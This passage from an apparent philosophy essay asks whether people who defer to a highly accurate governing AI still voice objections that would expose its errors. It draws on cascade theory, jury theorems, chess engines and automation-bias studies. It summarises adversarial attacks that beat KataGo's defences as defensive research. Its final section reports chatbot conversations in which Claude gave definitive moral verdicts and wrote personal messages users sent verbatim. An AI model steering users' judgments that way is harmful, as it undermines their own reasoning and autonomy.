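Forming an impression takes effort too, and someone who has already seen the AI's answer may not bother. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that thinking for oneself is irresponsible when experts are available, because it leads to more mistakes. *Six Roles for Inclination* replies that teachers can ask students to work out their own view but base their final opinion mostly on what experts think. The students learn to argue and explain, and are better prepared for questions on which no expert is available. These benefits go to the person who does the thinking, so they may be a better incentive than the auditors' gratitude, but they give her no reason to send anyone the result.

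The nurse may have a duty to object. Lackey's *The Duty to Object* (2020) argues that people can owe it to others to speak up when someone says something they believe is false or unwarranted. Lackey compares this duty to charity. It belongs primarily to groups, and how much each person owes depends on what others are doing and on her social position. As stated, the duty doesn't bind the nurse, because she no longer believes the AI's judgment is false. It could plausibly extend to judgments she would have rejected on her own, because reporting those also protects other people from mistakes. But people often leave charity to somebody else, and if thirty nurses share the worry about telephones, each can assume that another will write. Lackey's point about social position suggests who should go first. A senior doctor close to retirement has less to lose than an agency nurse on a weekly contract,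 and the auditors are more likely to read the doctor's letter.

If nobody writes, others may take the silence for agreement. Sanford Goldberg argues in *Conversational Pressure* (2020) that people normally expect anyone who rejects a claim to show it, so they may treat silence as acceptance unless something else, such as fear, would explain it. By that standard, the auditors would be right to take the nurse's silence as acceptance, since no one has threatened her and she does accept the budget line. They would be wrong only if they counted her acceptance as a second opinion in its favour.

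Her silence about a budget line could be informative if she regularly reported her disagreements. Suppose she reported 60 percent of them, chosen without regard to who was right. About 1.4 percent of the lines she didn't mention would then be wrong, compared with 2 percent of the whole budget. If she never reports a disagreement, the figure stays at 2 percent.

### What people need and want

Even Lewis makes an exception for tastes and personal circumstances. If Adam works best to Bach and Beatrice to Beethoven, they shouldn't compromise on a composer in between, because each knows best what helps them concentrate. Lewis would also believe someone who says a diet helped her back, but not if she then tells everyone else to follow it.

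A patient with heart failure can accept that telephone checks will save £2 million and that the AI has correctly predicted how many people will go back into hospital, and still say that he would rather see a nurse. He has evidence about his own preferences that the AI may lack, and its record on budgets gives him no reason to doubt that evidence.

That advantage might not last. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, cite an experiment in which a language model, given the transcript of a several-hour interview with a person, simulated that person's behaviour with 85 percent accuracy. A later system might predict what the patient will say about the visits better than he could himself. But predicting that he will mind is different from his telling the region that he minds. A pollster who knows how a woman will vote hasn't cast her vote, and she may want a say as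 well as an outcome that suits her.

Knowing what everybody wants doesn't settle what to do either. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options, which could be telephone checks, weekly visits and monthly visits. Four voters rank them in that order. Two prefer weekly visits, then monthly visits, then telephone checks. One prefers monthly visits, then weekly visits, then telephone checks. Telephone checks win if only first choices count, but weekly visits win by nine points to eight if a first place earns two points and a second place one. Even if all seven agreed about every fact, including one another's preferences, the three who want visits could still object to how the AI added up the preferences.

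Such objections are often grievances that don't point to an error. If the AI expected 10 patients in 100 to be unhappy without the visits and judged the saving worth it, ten unhappy letters match its forecast. Forty would show that the forecast was wrong. People's accounts of their circumstances can be more revealing than their wishes. A patient who complains "I can't hear the telephone" is also reporting a fact that could make the scheme fail for them. Similarly, when the nurse writes that a third of her patients never pick up, she is reporting something she still believes, not an opinion she has discarded.

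Deference can weaken even these statements. What people want depends partly on the choices they think they have, and a patient who trusts the AI may decide he never needed the visits.

### Being right and having the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund warns against concluding that someone should be in charge just because she knows best. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient, even if the patient needed the operation and would have agreed to it. A resident of the nurse's region could likewise be 99.9 percent sure that the AI made the best choice and still deny that the choice was the AI's to make.

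Estlund also argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that rule by the wise fails this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are. This second argument is harder to apply to the governing AI. If premise 2 is true, people know that the AI is more accurate, so they have no such disagreement on questions of fact, though they may well disagree on questions of value. Estlund's simpler point doesn't depend on disagreement about expertise.

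Cristina Lafont's 2019 book *Democracy without Shortcuts* objects to arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to political decisions, whether experts or a randomly chosen assembly make them. Lafont calls deference blind when the people who defer have no control over those who decide. The nurse has excellent evidence about the AI, so she isn't gullible. But if she can't make anyone reconsider or justify a budget line, she would still be deferring blindly, however good the AI's track record.

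Revel and Pénigaud apply this concern to AI systems that question people about their opinions and then summarise the group's views. They give several reasons why such a system shouldn't replace voting. Voters can see how a ballot counts them as equals, but can't see how a language model weighs what they tell it. A model can produce a plausible justification for almost any output, and it bears no moral responsibility for the result. Above all, people normally give their rulers authority only on certain conditions. Revel and Pénigaud fear that a superintelligent adviser's authority would become unconditional, "for who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" They conclude that people should use these systems to explore what they want, but not treat the output as binding.

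The complaint about unreliable explanations may not apply to later systems. The complaint about authority is more durable, but it seems to conflate objecting to the AI's judgments with objecting to its power to decide. Someone who isn't qualified to dispute an AI's judgment may still be entitled to end its mandate, just as voters can dismiss a finance minister whose job they couldn't do. If the region held a vote on the AI every four years, the AI's authority would stay conditional, but voters who never heard of any mistakes would have little except their grievances on which to base their decision.

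A serious argument against this objection is that if the AI's budgets keep many more people alive, anyone who insists on a human decision is asking patients to sacrifice their health for a principle. Some people will think the right to decide isn't worth that, and others will accept a worse budget in order to govern themselves. More evidence of the AI's accuracy makes the harm from human decisions look greater, but it can't show what self-government is worth. So someone can defer to the AI on every fact and still object to letting it decide. People who defer most thoroughly may have particular reason to object, since they can no longer check the AI by disagreeing with it.

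Objecting to any use of AI for a decision doesn't help much in finding mistakes, because a resident who thinks that no AI should set budgets will object to the good budget lines and the bad ones alike. A narrower complaint about procedure can help more. If a nurse protests that nobody consulted the people who make the visits, she has identified a way an error could have got in.

### Deferring about right and wrong

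All of this assumes that the nurse defers to the AI about facts but keeps her own values. If she should defer about values too, she also loses the objection that saving £2 million doesn't justify 40 readmissions.

Alison Hills argued in a 2009 paper, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, that there is something wrong with taking moral answers on trust, even from a reliable adviser. Someone who does so may learn that an act is wrong without understanding why. In a later account, which *Six Roles for Inclination* summarises, Hills treats understanding why something is true as the ability to explain why, defend the explanation against objections and refute rival explanations. Without that ability, the nurse couldn't justify the cut to a patient or recognise a case in which the same reasoning would be cruel. Hills also thinks that people should do the right thing for the reasons that make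 it right, and an AI's recommendation isn't one of those reasons.

David Enoch's 2014 paper *A Defense of Moral Deference* replies that other people suffer from a person's moral mistakes, so she may be required to defer if doing so would lower her risk of wronging them. Suppose there is a right answer about how to weigh money against readmissions, the AI finds it 90 percent of the time and the nurse 70 percent, and every mistake wrongs one patient. Over 100 decisions, she would wrong 30 patients by following her own judgment and 10 by following the AI's. It would be hard to justify wronging 20 more patients for the sake of her moral understanding.

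Enoch's position seems stronger when others are at risk and the figures are known. But the two positions are closer than they look if the nurse can act on the AI's answer and keep thinking about the question. *Six Roles for Inclination* gives an example in which Ash works out the correct explanation of why some cicadas emerge only every 13 years, then stops believing it because Violet claims to have a better one. Ash could probably still explain and defend her theory, so she arguably keeps some understanding without the belief. A nurse who defers could likewise keep her moral impression and test it against the AI's reasons. Hills could answer that people lose such abilities if they never act on them, which seems likely, and that the nurse still wouldn't be acting for the right reasons.

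People may not need to revise some of their moral beliefs when a more accurate AI disagrees. *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) argues that conciliationism, the view that people should move towards those who disagree with them, can't satisfactorily explain why certain moral disagreements shouldn't move us. If an otherwise excellent AI recommended leaving dying patients alone to save on night staff, most people would lose confidence in the AI but not in their own view.

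Enoch's argument also depends on knowing that the AI has the lower risk of wrongdoing, and the credentials problem makes that hard. So for now, the nurse may keep her objection about readmissions. If someone established premise 2 for values, premise 3 would become more plausible for moral objections too.

### Which statements would reveal an error

A statement helps an auditor if people make it much more often about wrong lines than about right ones. The nurse disagrees with 70 percent of the AI's wrong lines and 30 percent of its right ones. The other frequencies in this table are invented to show how much the differences matter. Each line has a 2 percent chance of being wrong before anyone comments on it.

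| Statement | How often people make it about a wrong line | How often about a right line | Chance that the line is wrong, given the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would have chosen otherwise" | 70% | 30% | 4.5% |
| "I would rather see a nurse" | 50% | 40% | 2.5% |
| "A third of my patients never pick up" | 30% | 2% | 23% |
| "An AI shouldn't be deciding this" | 20% | 20% | 2% |

Someone who defers completely on the facts about the budget can sincerely make all four statements. If "objection" includes any of these statements that would help expose a mistake, premise 3 is false. If it means only the claim that a budget line is wrong, the premise is true, but the errors can be found in other ways.

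A defender of the argument can still make the weaker claim that people who defer rarely have enough reason to say any of this, and the nurse's case supports it. The observation about unanswered calls would be far more useful to an auditor than her opinion of the budget, and she is sure it is true. She doesn't send it because she trusts the AI to know it already.

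## What the objections of many less accurate people are worth

According to premise 4, the governing AI still makes some errors that outside objections would reveal. One person's objection is very weak evidence of an error. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time would be right in only about one in 250 of her disagreements with an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. But other people in the region besides the nurse have opinions about telephone checks, and if enough people object to the same decision, their objections together could be strong evidence against it. How strong depends on whether people make their mistakes independently and whether they know anything the AI doesn't.

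### Five people who are each probably wrong

Suppose again that the question is yes or no, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that everyone's errors are independent. Before anybody comments, the odds that the AI is wrong are 1 to 999. People disagree with it 80 percent of the time when it is wrong and 20 percent of the time when it is right, so each person who disagrees multiplies those odds by 4. Each person who agrees divides them by 4, so only the margin matters. If n is the number of people who disagree minus the number who agree, the odds that the AI is wrong are

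4ⁿ to 999

With a margin of five, the odds that the AI is wrong are 1,024 to 999, so it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The table gives the chance of this for other margins and for AIs of different accuracy.

| Margin against the AI | AI right 98% of the time | AI right 99.9% of the time | AI right 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
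| 3 | 57% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 84% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 51% | 9% |
| 6 | 99% | 80% | 29% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 94% | 62% |

If the AI's mistakes become ten times rarer, a group needs a margin only one or two people larger to make up for it.

None of the five people has to be overconfident for this to work. Each knows only that she herself disagrees with the AI, and on that evidence she should be 99.6 percent sure that she is mistaken. In a million questions, all five would disagree with the AI on about 647, and the AI would be wrong on about 328 of those. If each of them keeps quiet because she is probably mistaken, the auditors will go on treating each of the 647 answers as having a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, when they should put the chance at about 1 in 2.

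Larger groups do better. Suppose 25 people, each wrong one time in five, answer every question, and the auditors recheck the AI's answer whenever at least 15 of them disagree with it. If the assumptions held, over a million questions the auditors would find about 994 of the AI's 1,000 mistakes and recheck only about 14 correct answers.

The auditors would also need to know how many people agreed with the AI. Suppose 1,000 nurses consider a budget line, and 1 percent of those who disagree with the AI write in. About 200 nurses will disagree if the AI is right and 800 if it is wrong, so the auditors should expect two letters if it is right and eight if it is wrong. Five letters then multiply the odds of a mistake by only about 2.5, which leaves a 0.25 percent chance that the AI is wrong. A mistake becomes more likely than not only at ten letters. The writers must also have reached their views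 independently, because if four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, the five letters should count as one.

### How people hide evidence by following one another

Watching what people do is a poor way for auditors to find out what they think when those people also watch one another. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe people who choose in turn, each with a private clue about which option is better. Each person sees what the earlier people chose but not their clues. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to copy the others whatever her own clue suggests.

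For example, suppose some clinics, with no AI to advise them, are deciding one after another whether to replace home visits with telephone checks. Each runs a small trial that has an 80 percent chance of favouring the better option. If a clinic's evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin. Home visits are better, but the first two trials happen to favour telephone checks.

1. The first clinic's trial favours telephones, so it switches.
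2. The second clinic's trial also favours telephones, so it switches too.
3. The third clinic's trial favours visits. The first switch tells it as much as seeing the first trial would. The second switch tells it less, because the second clinic might have got the opposite result and tossed a coin. The odds in favour of telephones are 4 from the first switch, times 1.5 from the second, times ¼ from its own trial, which makes 1.5 to 1. So it switches, although its own evidence was correct.
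4. The fourth clinic realises that the third would have switched whatever its trial showed, so it learns nothing from the third clinic's choice. It is in the same position as the third clinic was, and it switches as well.

Every later clinic does the same, even though about four in five of their trials favour visits. A formula in the paper gives about a 14 percent chance that clinics like these settle on the worse option, which is a little better than the 20 percent risk each would run by relying on its own trial. But if 25 clinics published their results, the chance that most of the trials would favour the worse option would be only about 0.04 percent.

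A clinic could publish its result and still follow the crowd, just as the nurse can report her own impression and still carry out the budget. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if everyone can see the earlier clues, a long enough run of contrary ones will change what people do. They also calculate that even a few public clues help. A group of 1,000 people whose clues are right 75 percent of the time ends up making the right choice about 81 percent of the time with no public clues, 86 percent with an average of one in the whole sequence, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

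When a governing AI answers first, the cascade starts at once. The paper's "fashion leader" result is that if the person with the most accurate clue chooses first, everyone else copies her. After an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time has answered, the first person with an 80 percent clue should follow it, and so should the thousandth. These people do far better than the clinics, but their cascade is much harder to break. A single published trial in favour of visits would make the clinics start using their own results again. With the AI, four people would have to publish contrary opinions before a fifth who privately disagreed had reason to side with them.

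The paper also shows that people can be better off with a slightly less accurate leader. If the leader is right 81 percent of the time and everyone else 80 percent, they all copy the leader and are right 81 percent of the time. If the leader is right only 79 percent of the time, the second person relies on her own clue. The third can then weigh two separate opinions alongside her own clue, and is right about 89 percent of the time. This is no reason to give up an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time, but it shows how much information people can lose by deferring to someone only slightly more accurate than they are.

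Someone who reveals her own clue instead of copying the others helps the people who choose after her. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) argue that cascades are usefully understood in terms of cooperation, and they doubt claims that real groups succeed because their members are irrational. On this view, a nurse can report a disagreement in which she is probably wrong as a contribution to a shared effort, much as people pay taxes without expecting their own payment to build a road.

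### Good reasoners in a bad group

*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) gives a more general account of how sensible people can form a group that inquires badly. The thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and that irrational individuals can form a rational one; it is not about independent errors.

They prove versions of it in a model of scientific research. In each round, every scientist chooses one of several theories or treatments to test, and sees her own results and those of her closest colleagues. A method counts as good if the chance that she is working on the best option approaches 100 percent over time. A scientist working alone can meet this standard by testing an option picked at random with probability 1/n in round n, and otherwise testing whichever option has done best so far. Her random tests become rarer but never stop,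 because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit.

Suppose she experiments less when her colleagues supply more of the evidence. If she performs a third of the tests she sees, her rate of random testing might fall to 1/n³. The sum 1 + ⅛ + 1/27 + … is about 1.2, so she should expect to make only about one random test in her career. If her colleagues do the same, they can all settle early on an inferior treatment and never discover that it is inferior.

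The reverse can happen too. Suppose each scientist has a favourite option. She tests it with probability 1/n and otherwise tests whichever option has done best so far. Alone, she may never find the best option, because she tests only her favourite and the best performer so far. But if every option is somebody's favourite, somebody keeps testing the best one. Her colleagues see the results and gradually adopt it, and so do their colleagues.

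The nurses who defer resemble the scientists who cut back on their own experiments. Each nurse stops checking because the AI supplies better evidence than she could, and eventually nobody in the region checks. The comparison is loose, since the theorems concern what happens after infinitely many rounds, and the region needs to find its mistakes sooner than that. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also show that one half of the thesis fails under a stricter standard. If every member uses a method that would find the best option whatever the other people did, then the group finds it too. A critic could use this to deny that "no one reasoned badly" in the nurse's region, because deferring works well there only while somebody else keeps checking. But it seems harsh to call the nurse irrational for deferring, since she would be wrong far more often if she trusted herself.

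Zollman simulated networks of researchers to see how long their disagreements should last. When everyone saw every result at once, a few unlucky results could turn the whole group against the better option, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have changed their minds. Groups whose members saw only their neighbours' results found the better option more often. Well-connected groups also did well if their members were stubborn, but groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree. Groups benefit from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough to give each option a fair test and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* builds on this work and argues that many ways of improving a group's solutions, including sparse networks and people's reluctance to change their habits,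 work by increasing transient diversity.

Research on stomach ulcers shows what can happen when too few people keep testing an idea that looks wrong. In 1954 a large study of stomach biopsies found no bacteria, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but few people were still looking for it, and the idea took about thirty years to recover. A governing AI that ends home visits everywhere creates a similar problem. The benefit of poor communication depends heavily on the details of the simulations, so they are weak grounds for concluding that people should know less about one another's opinions. The safer lesson is that somebody should still be testing the option that looks worse.

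### When most people make the same mistake

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic theorem about pooled judgment in 1785. It applies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, to a majority vote on a question with two possible answers. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the example of 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time and whose majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

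Real people share schools, newspapers and intuitions, so they often make the same mistake, as most of them do in the Monty Hall puzzle. Suppose a shared misconception misleads most people, but not the AI, on 5 percent of questions. In a large enough group, the majority is then wrong on those questions and right on all the others. It will object to 95 percent of the AI's mistakes and to 5 percent of its correct answers, so its objection multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. If those odds were 1 to 999, they become 19 to 999, a chance of about 2 percent. A million objectors are then no stronger evidence than one objector who is right 95 percent of the time.

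Making people better at spotting the AI's mistakes would hardly help. Even if the majority objected every time the AI was wrong, an objection would multiply the odds that the AI was wrong by only 20, because the majority would still object to one correct answer in 20. If misconceptions affected 1 percent of questions instead of 5, an objection would raise the chance that the AI was wrong to 9 percent. For a huge majority to be as credible as the AI, shared misconceptions would have to be as rare as the AI's mistakes. If the AI has learned some of the same misconceptions from human writing, most people won't object to those mistakes.

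A 2 percent chance of a mistake isn't enough to overturn the AI's answer, but it is about 19 times the usual rate. In a million questions, the majority would object to about 50,900 answers, including 950 of the AI's 1,000 mistakes. Auditors would find 95 percent of the mistakes by rechecking only those answers, about 5 percent of the total.

To get more than this out of a crowd, the auditors need people with different blind spots. *Value of independence between experts* argues that no purely formal proof can show that more autonomous experts are more reliable. It holds that autonomy is valuable because a group with more critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a hypothesis in error. Suppose that nurses, patients and accountants each have misconceptions about 5 percent of questions, and that each group's misconceptions are unrelated to the others'. If large majorities of two groups object,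 the odds that the AI is wrong are multiplied by 19 × 19, or 361, which brings the probability to about 27 percent. If large majorities of all three object, the probability is about 87 percent, which is higher than the objections of a million similar people could make it.

These groups could still end up making the same mistakes if they all listen to the AI. Estlund argues that an opinion leader need not destroy the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. The theorem allows voters to influence one another, as long as one voter's being right doesn't make another more likely to be right. In one of his examples, the leader is right 80 percent of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60 percent of the time and are each right 60 percent of the time. They are both right on 36 percent of questions, as independence predicts (0.6 × 0.6). In his comparison case, where the voters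 don't defer, each is right only 55 percent of the time. So voters can gain accuracy from a leader without making their errors more alike.

They can't do this by deferring completely to a leader who is sometimes wrong, because then they are all wrong together. Deferring only some of the time doesn't work either if they choose those times at random. For a leader and voters who are right at least half the time, and voters who agree with the leader at least half the time, Estlund's condition is that each voter should be right at least as often as she agrees with the leader. A little algebra shows what this demands. Let x be the leader's accuracy, y the share of questions on which she agrees with the leader, and d the share on which the leader is wrong and she disagrees. Then

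her accuracy = x + y − 1 + 2d

This is at least y only if d is at least half of 1 − x, the leader's error rate, which means she has to reject at least half of the leader's mistakes. A nurse who always defers to the AI rejects none of them. If she follows it on 95 percent of questions, at least half of its mistakes have to be among the other 5 percent, which is plausible only if she knows what kinds of question it is bad at.

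*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) describes the paradox that Condorcet's theorem can fail when the leader's opinions are reliable. But a population that copies an AI is still right 99.9 percent of the time, and loses only the further improvement that separate opinions could have brought.

### When the AI already has everything people know

If the AI already has everything that people know about a question, and weighs it better than they do, even objections from very different people might add no information once the auditors know the AI's judgment. In that case, the AI's judgment is said to screen off the objections.

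Suppose an AI and a doctor look at the same scan. The AI extracts everything the scan shows about the patient and puts the chance of a fracture at 97 percent. The doctor sees less in it and thinks there is no fracture. Her opinion is a blurred copy of evidence that the AI has already weighed, so the right figure is still 97 percent, and it would be the same if a thousand more doctors agreed with her. In symbols:

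P(the AI is wrong | its evidence and people's objections) = P(the AI is wrong | its evidence)

The calculation about the five objectors assumed that people object four times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Where screening off holds, people looking at the same evidence object equally often in both cases, so each objection leaves the odds unchanged.

This works only if the AI states how sure it is in each case. If it only says "fracture", a doctor's disagreement suggests that the scan is hard to read, and the AI probably makes more mistakes on hard scans. But if it gives an accurate probability for each patient, that probability already accounts for the difficulty. An AI that attaches 98 percent confidence to every budget line hasn't accounted for how hard each line is, which is partly why the nurse's disagreement was useful to the auditors.

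If screening off held for every question, premise 4 would be false. The AI would still make some mistakes, because even a perfect reasoner can have misleading evidence. But objections couldn't help anyone find those mistakes, and the nurse's silence would do no harm.

Chess is the strongest case that this can happen. Both sides see the whole board, so a person advising an engine (a chess-playing program) has no private facts to offer and can only weigh the position differently. For a while, that different judgment helped. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which teams of people and programs beat the best humans and the best machines playing alone. The programs were already superhuman, but the human team members reported that they had worked out where they were stronger than the program and where it was stronger than them.

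Engines have become much stronger since then. On some tasks, a person and an engine together do better than either alone, while on others the stronger partner does at least as well by itself. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, describes a shifting boundary between the two. It also warns that an engine can help someone play much better even if she adds nothing to the engine's play, so researchers have to compare the team with the engine alone to find out whether she contributes. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player of correspondence chess, in which people send their moves by post or online, remembers winning a 1996 tournament with nine more wins than losses. The article warns that if engines make correspondence chess irrelevant, other professions may not be far behind.

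Some players think they still contribute. In the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player says that people search opening books for mistakes that computers can't easily spot, and then steer their opponents into them. The same player would also compare several engines, knowing the strengths and weaknesses of each. This is one player's opinion, not a controlled comparison, but in some positions a person can see what a top engine misses. The Spectator described a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish, one of the best engines, evaluated its position as essentially a certain win. Its opponent, the engine Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen to reach a position that people can easily see is not won. Anyone who had pointed this out to Stockfish's supporters would have been right, but no human was needed to find the idea because Leela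 had already found it.

Shoresh also combined Leela with Maia, a program that imitates human players, and found that the combination could in principle improve play a lot. This required choosing which program to trust in each position, and a network trained to make that choice, without any chess expertise, did it better than an expert. So human-like judgment may still add something to a superhuman engine, even if people aren't the best judges of when to use it.

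### What people know about their own lives

An AI assessing a health budget, unlike one playing chess, lacks much of the relevant information. A patient knows that he can't hear the telephone, and a nurse knows which of her patients hide their symptoms from strangers. If these facts never reached the AI, they can still be a reason to revise its judgment. Some will reach it through medical records or telephone logs, and a capable enough AI might work out from these who is deaf. But many facts reach it only if somebody reports them. If people stop reporting them because they assume the AI already has them, that assumption will be false.

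Facts of this kind also pool better than opinions. Suppose the AI assumed that 5 percent of patients wouldn't answer the telephone, and a nurse reports that 10 of her 30 don't. That is far too many to be chance, though her patients might be unusual. If 20 nurses in different towns report the same thing, it becomes hard to believe that all their patients are unusual. A misconception about heart failure could distort all 20 nurses' opinions, but it wouldn't affect how many of their patients answer the telephone. Once the AI has weighed these reports properly, its next judgment may well screen off the nurses' opinions about the budget, but only because the nurses reported what they saw.

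### The Go programs with a blind spot

The nurse had a slightly different worry. The AI had a record of the unanswered calls, but she suspected that it had misread them. A system far better than people can misread something in plain view, as the board game Go shows. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. The best programs have been stronger than any human for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. The new program found a way to trap a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, and could win this way even when KataGo did ten million steps of search before each move. The team's Go expert learned the strategy and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs without computer help.

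KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by training it on positions from such games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 65 percent of its games against the version of December 2023. The developer added more positions, and another attacker then won 56 percent of its games against the version of May 2024, even though that version did 16 times as much searching. The extra training helped somewhat, since these attackers won less often than the original had against an unprotected KataGo. The researchers tried three kinds of defence in all, and attackers beat each of them, although people can easily play the positions correctly.

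In these positions, KataGo's overall record was a poor guide to who was right. Its human critics' judgment added information to KataGo's own, even though KataGo had access to the whole board and was much better at Go than they were.

This is good evidence that a superhuman system can make mistakes that much weaker players could recognise. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, which says that people's objections would reveal such mistakes. KataGo had been public since 2019, but the blind spot went unnoticed until researchers built a program to look for weaknesses. Positions like these rarely come up unless an opponent aims for them, so people watching ordinary games had little to object to. Premise 4 is therefore more convincing about facts from people's own lives than about flaws in the AI's reasoning. With a health budget, suppliers could exploit such flaws as an opponent would. A company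 that discovered which kinds of bid the AI overrates would have a strong incentive to keep submitting them without telling the auditors.

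## How people behave when a source is nearly always right

The nurse estimates from the AI's record how far to trust it, and acts on that estimate. The argument depends on real people behaving much as she does. Researchers have found that people sometimes over-rely on an AI, following it more than its reliability on that kind of question warrants, and sometimes ignore it when they shouldn't. These experiments have mostly used AIs that are wrong far more often than the governing AI would be, because an experiment with hardly any wrong answers reveals little about how people respond to wrong answers.

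### Adopting a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that tempts most people. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot beside each question. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

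People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer about 80 percent of the time. People who worked alone got 45.8 percent of the questions right, compared with 71 percent for people whose chatbot was right and 31.5 percent for people whose chatbot was wrong. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

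The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure. If people did as well as the solitary group whenever they left the chatbot closed, then opening a wrong one lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points, still a large effect.

Whether the participants relied on the chatbot too much depends on what they could have known. Someone who is right 46 percent of the time, and knows that the chatbot is right half the time, has almost no reason to prefer its answer to her own. By that standard, the participants trusted it far too much. But nobody had told them how often it was right, and anyone who had found chatbots good at puzzles could reasonably have expected this one to be good too. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that performs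 better on average can be the best policy.

Their third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right, so they could find out that the chatbot made mistakes. They rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They had become better at telling the two apart. Even so, when they asked for the chatbot's answer and it was wrong, they adopted it more often than not. That looks like over-reliance, even allowing for the mistakes they would have made alone. The experiment changed pay and feedback together, so it can't show which of them helped.

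The results for confidence give even less reason to expect people to object. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77 percent confident in their answers on average, compared with 65 percent for people without it, and those who had received more wrong answers from it weren't detectably less confident. Unlike the nurse, who starts with a doubt and talks herself out of it, many of these people may never have had any doubt.

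However, some people hardly used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted it once or never, and their accuracy was about the same whether it was set to give right or wrong answers. They trusted AI less than the other participants did and liked effortful thinking somewhat more, but they scored no higher on an intelligence test. If a third of a population still worked things out for themselves, they would be a useful source of independent opinions. But it is easier to justify distrusting a chatbot of unknown quality than an AI with a published record of being right 98 times in 100, so fewer people might refuse to rely on the governing AI.

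### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

Professionals have more to lose from a mistake and more knowledge with which to spot one, yet in the best-known earlier study they did much worse when an AI's suggestion was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a cancer-risk category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

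A newer study found that expertise protected people better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with an AI's markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy spot as an aneurysm.

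The three least experienced radiologists were sure that there was no aneurysm at the spots the AI had wrongly flagged in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. With the AI, they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false findings, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced radiologists were sure in 19 of 30 readings either way. Three people in each group are too few to show how much experience protects against the AI's errors. The researchers had shown everyone five examples of the AI being right, partly to build trust in it.

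The novices were sensible to follow the AI on the real aneurysms, since they found 69 percent of them without it and all of them with it. But they relied too much on its false alarms.

Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding by the AI even if they doubted it, because of what might happen in court if they were wrong. This bears directly on premise 3. Another said that AI findings unsettle the doctors who order the scans, so a radiologist who disagrees with a finding has to justify the disagreement. Like anyone silenced by a threat, these radiologists still have an objection, and changing the rules about who gets blamed might lead them to voice it.

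Many of the nine also assumed that the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. A false alarm prompts a radiologist to check the spot. The nurse's unanswered calls are more like a missed aneurysm, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

### Asking a chatbot who is in the wrong

People also ask chatbots questions that have no established right answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that risked distorting the user's picture of reality or leading them to value judgments or actions that weren't really their own. In some, Claude gave a definitive moral verdict on a third person. In others, it wrote an entire message on a sensitive personal matter, which the user appeared to send word for word. Riskier conversations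 became more common over time, and users rated them more highly.

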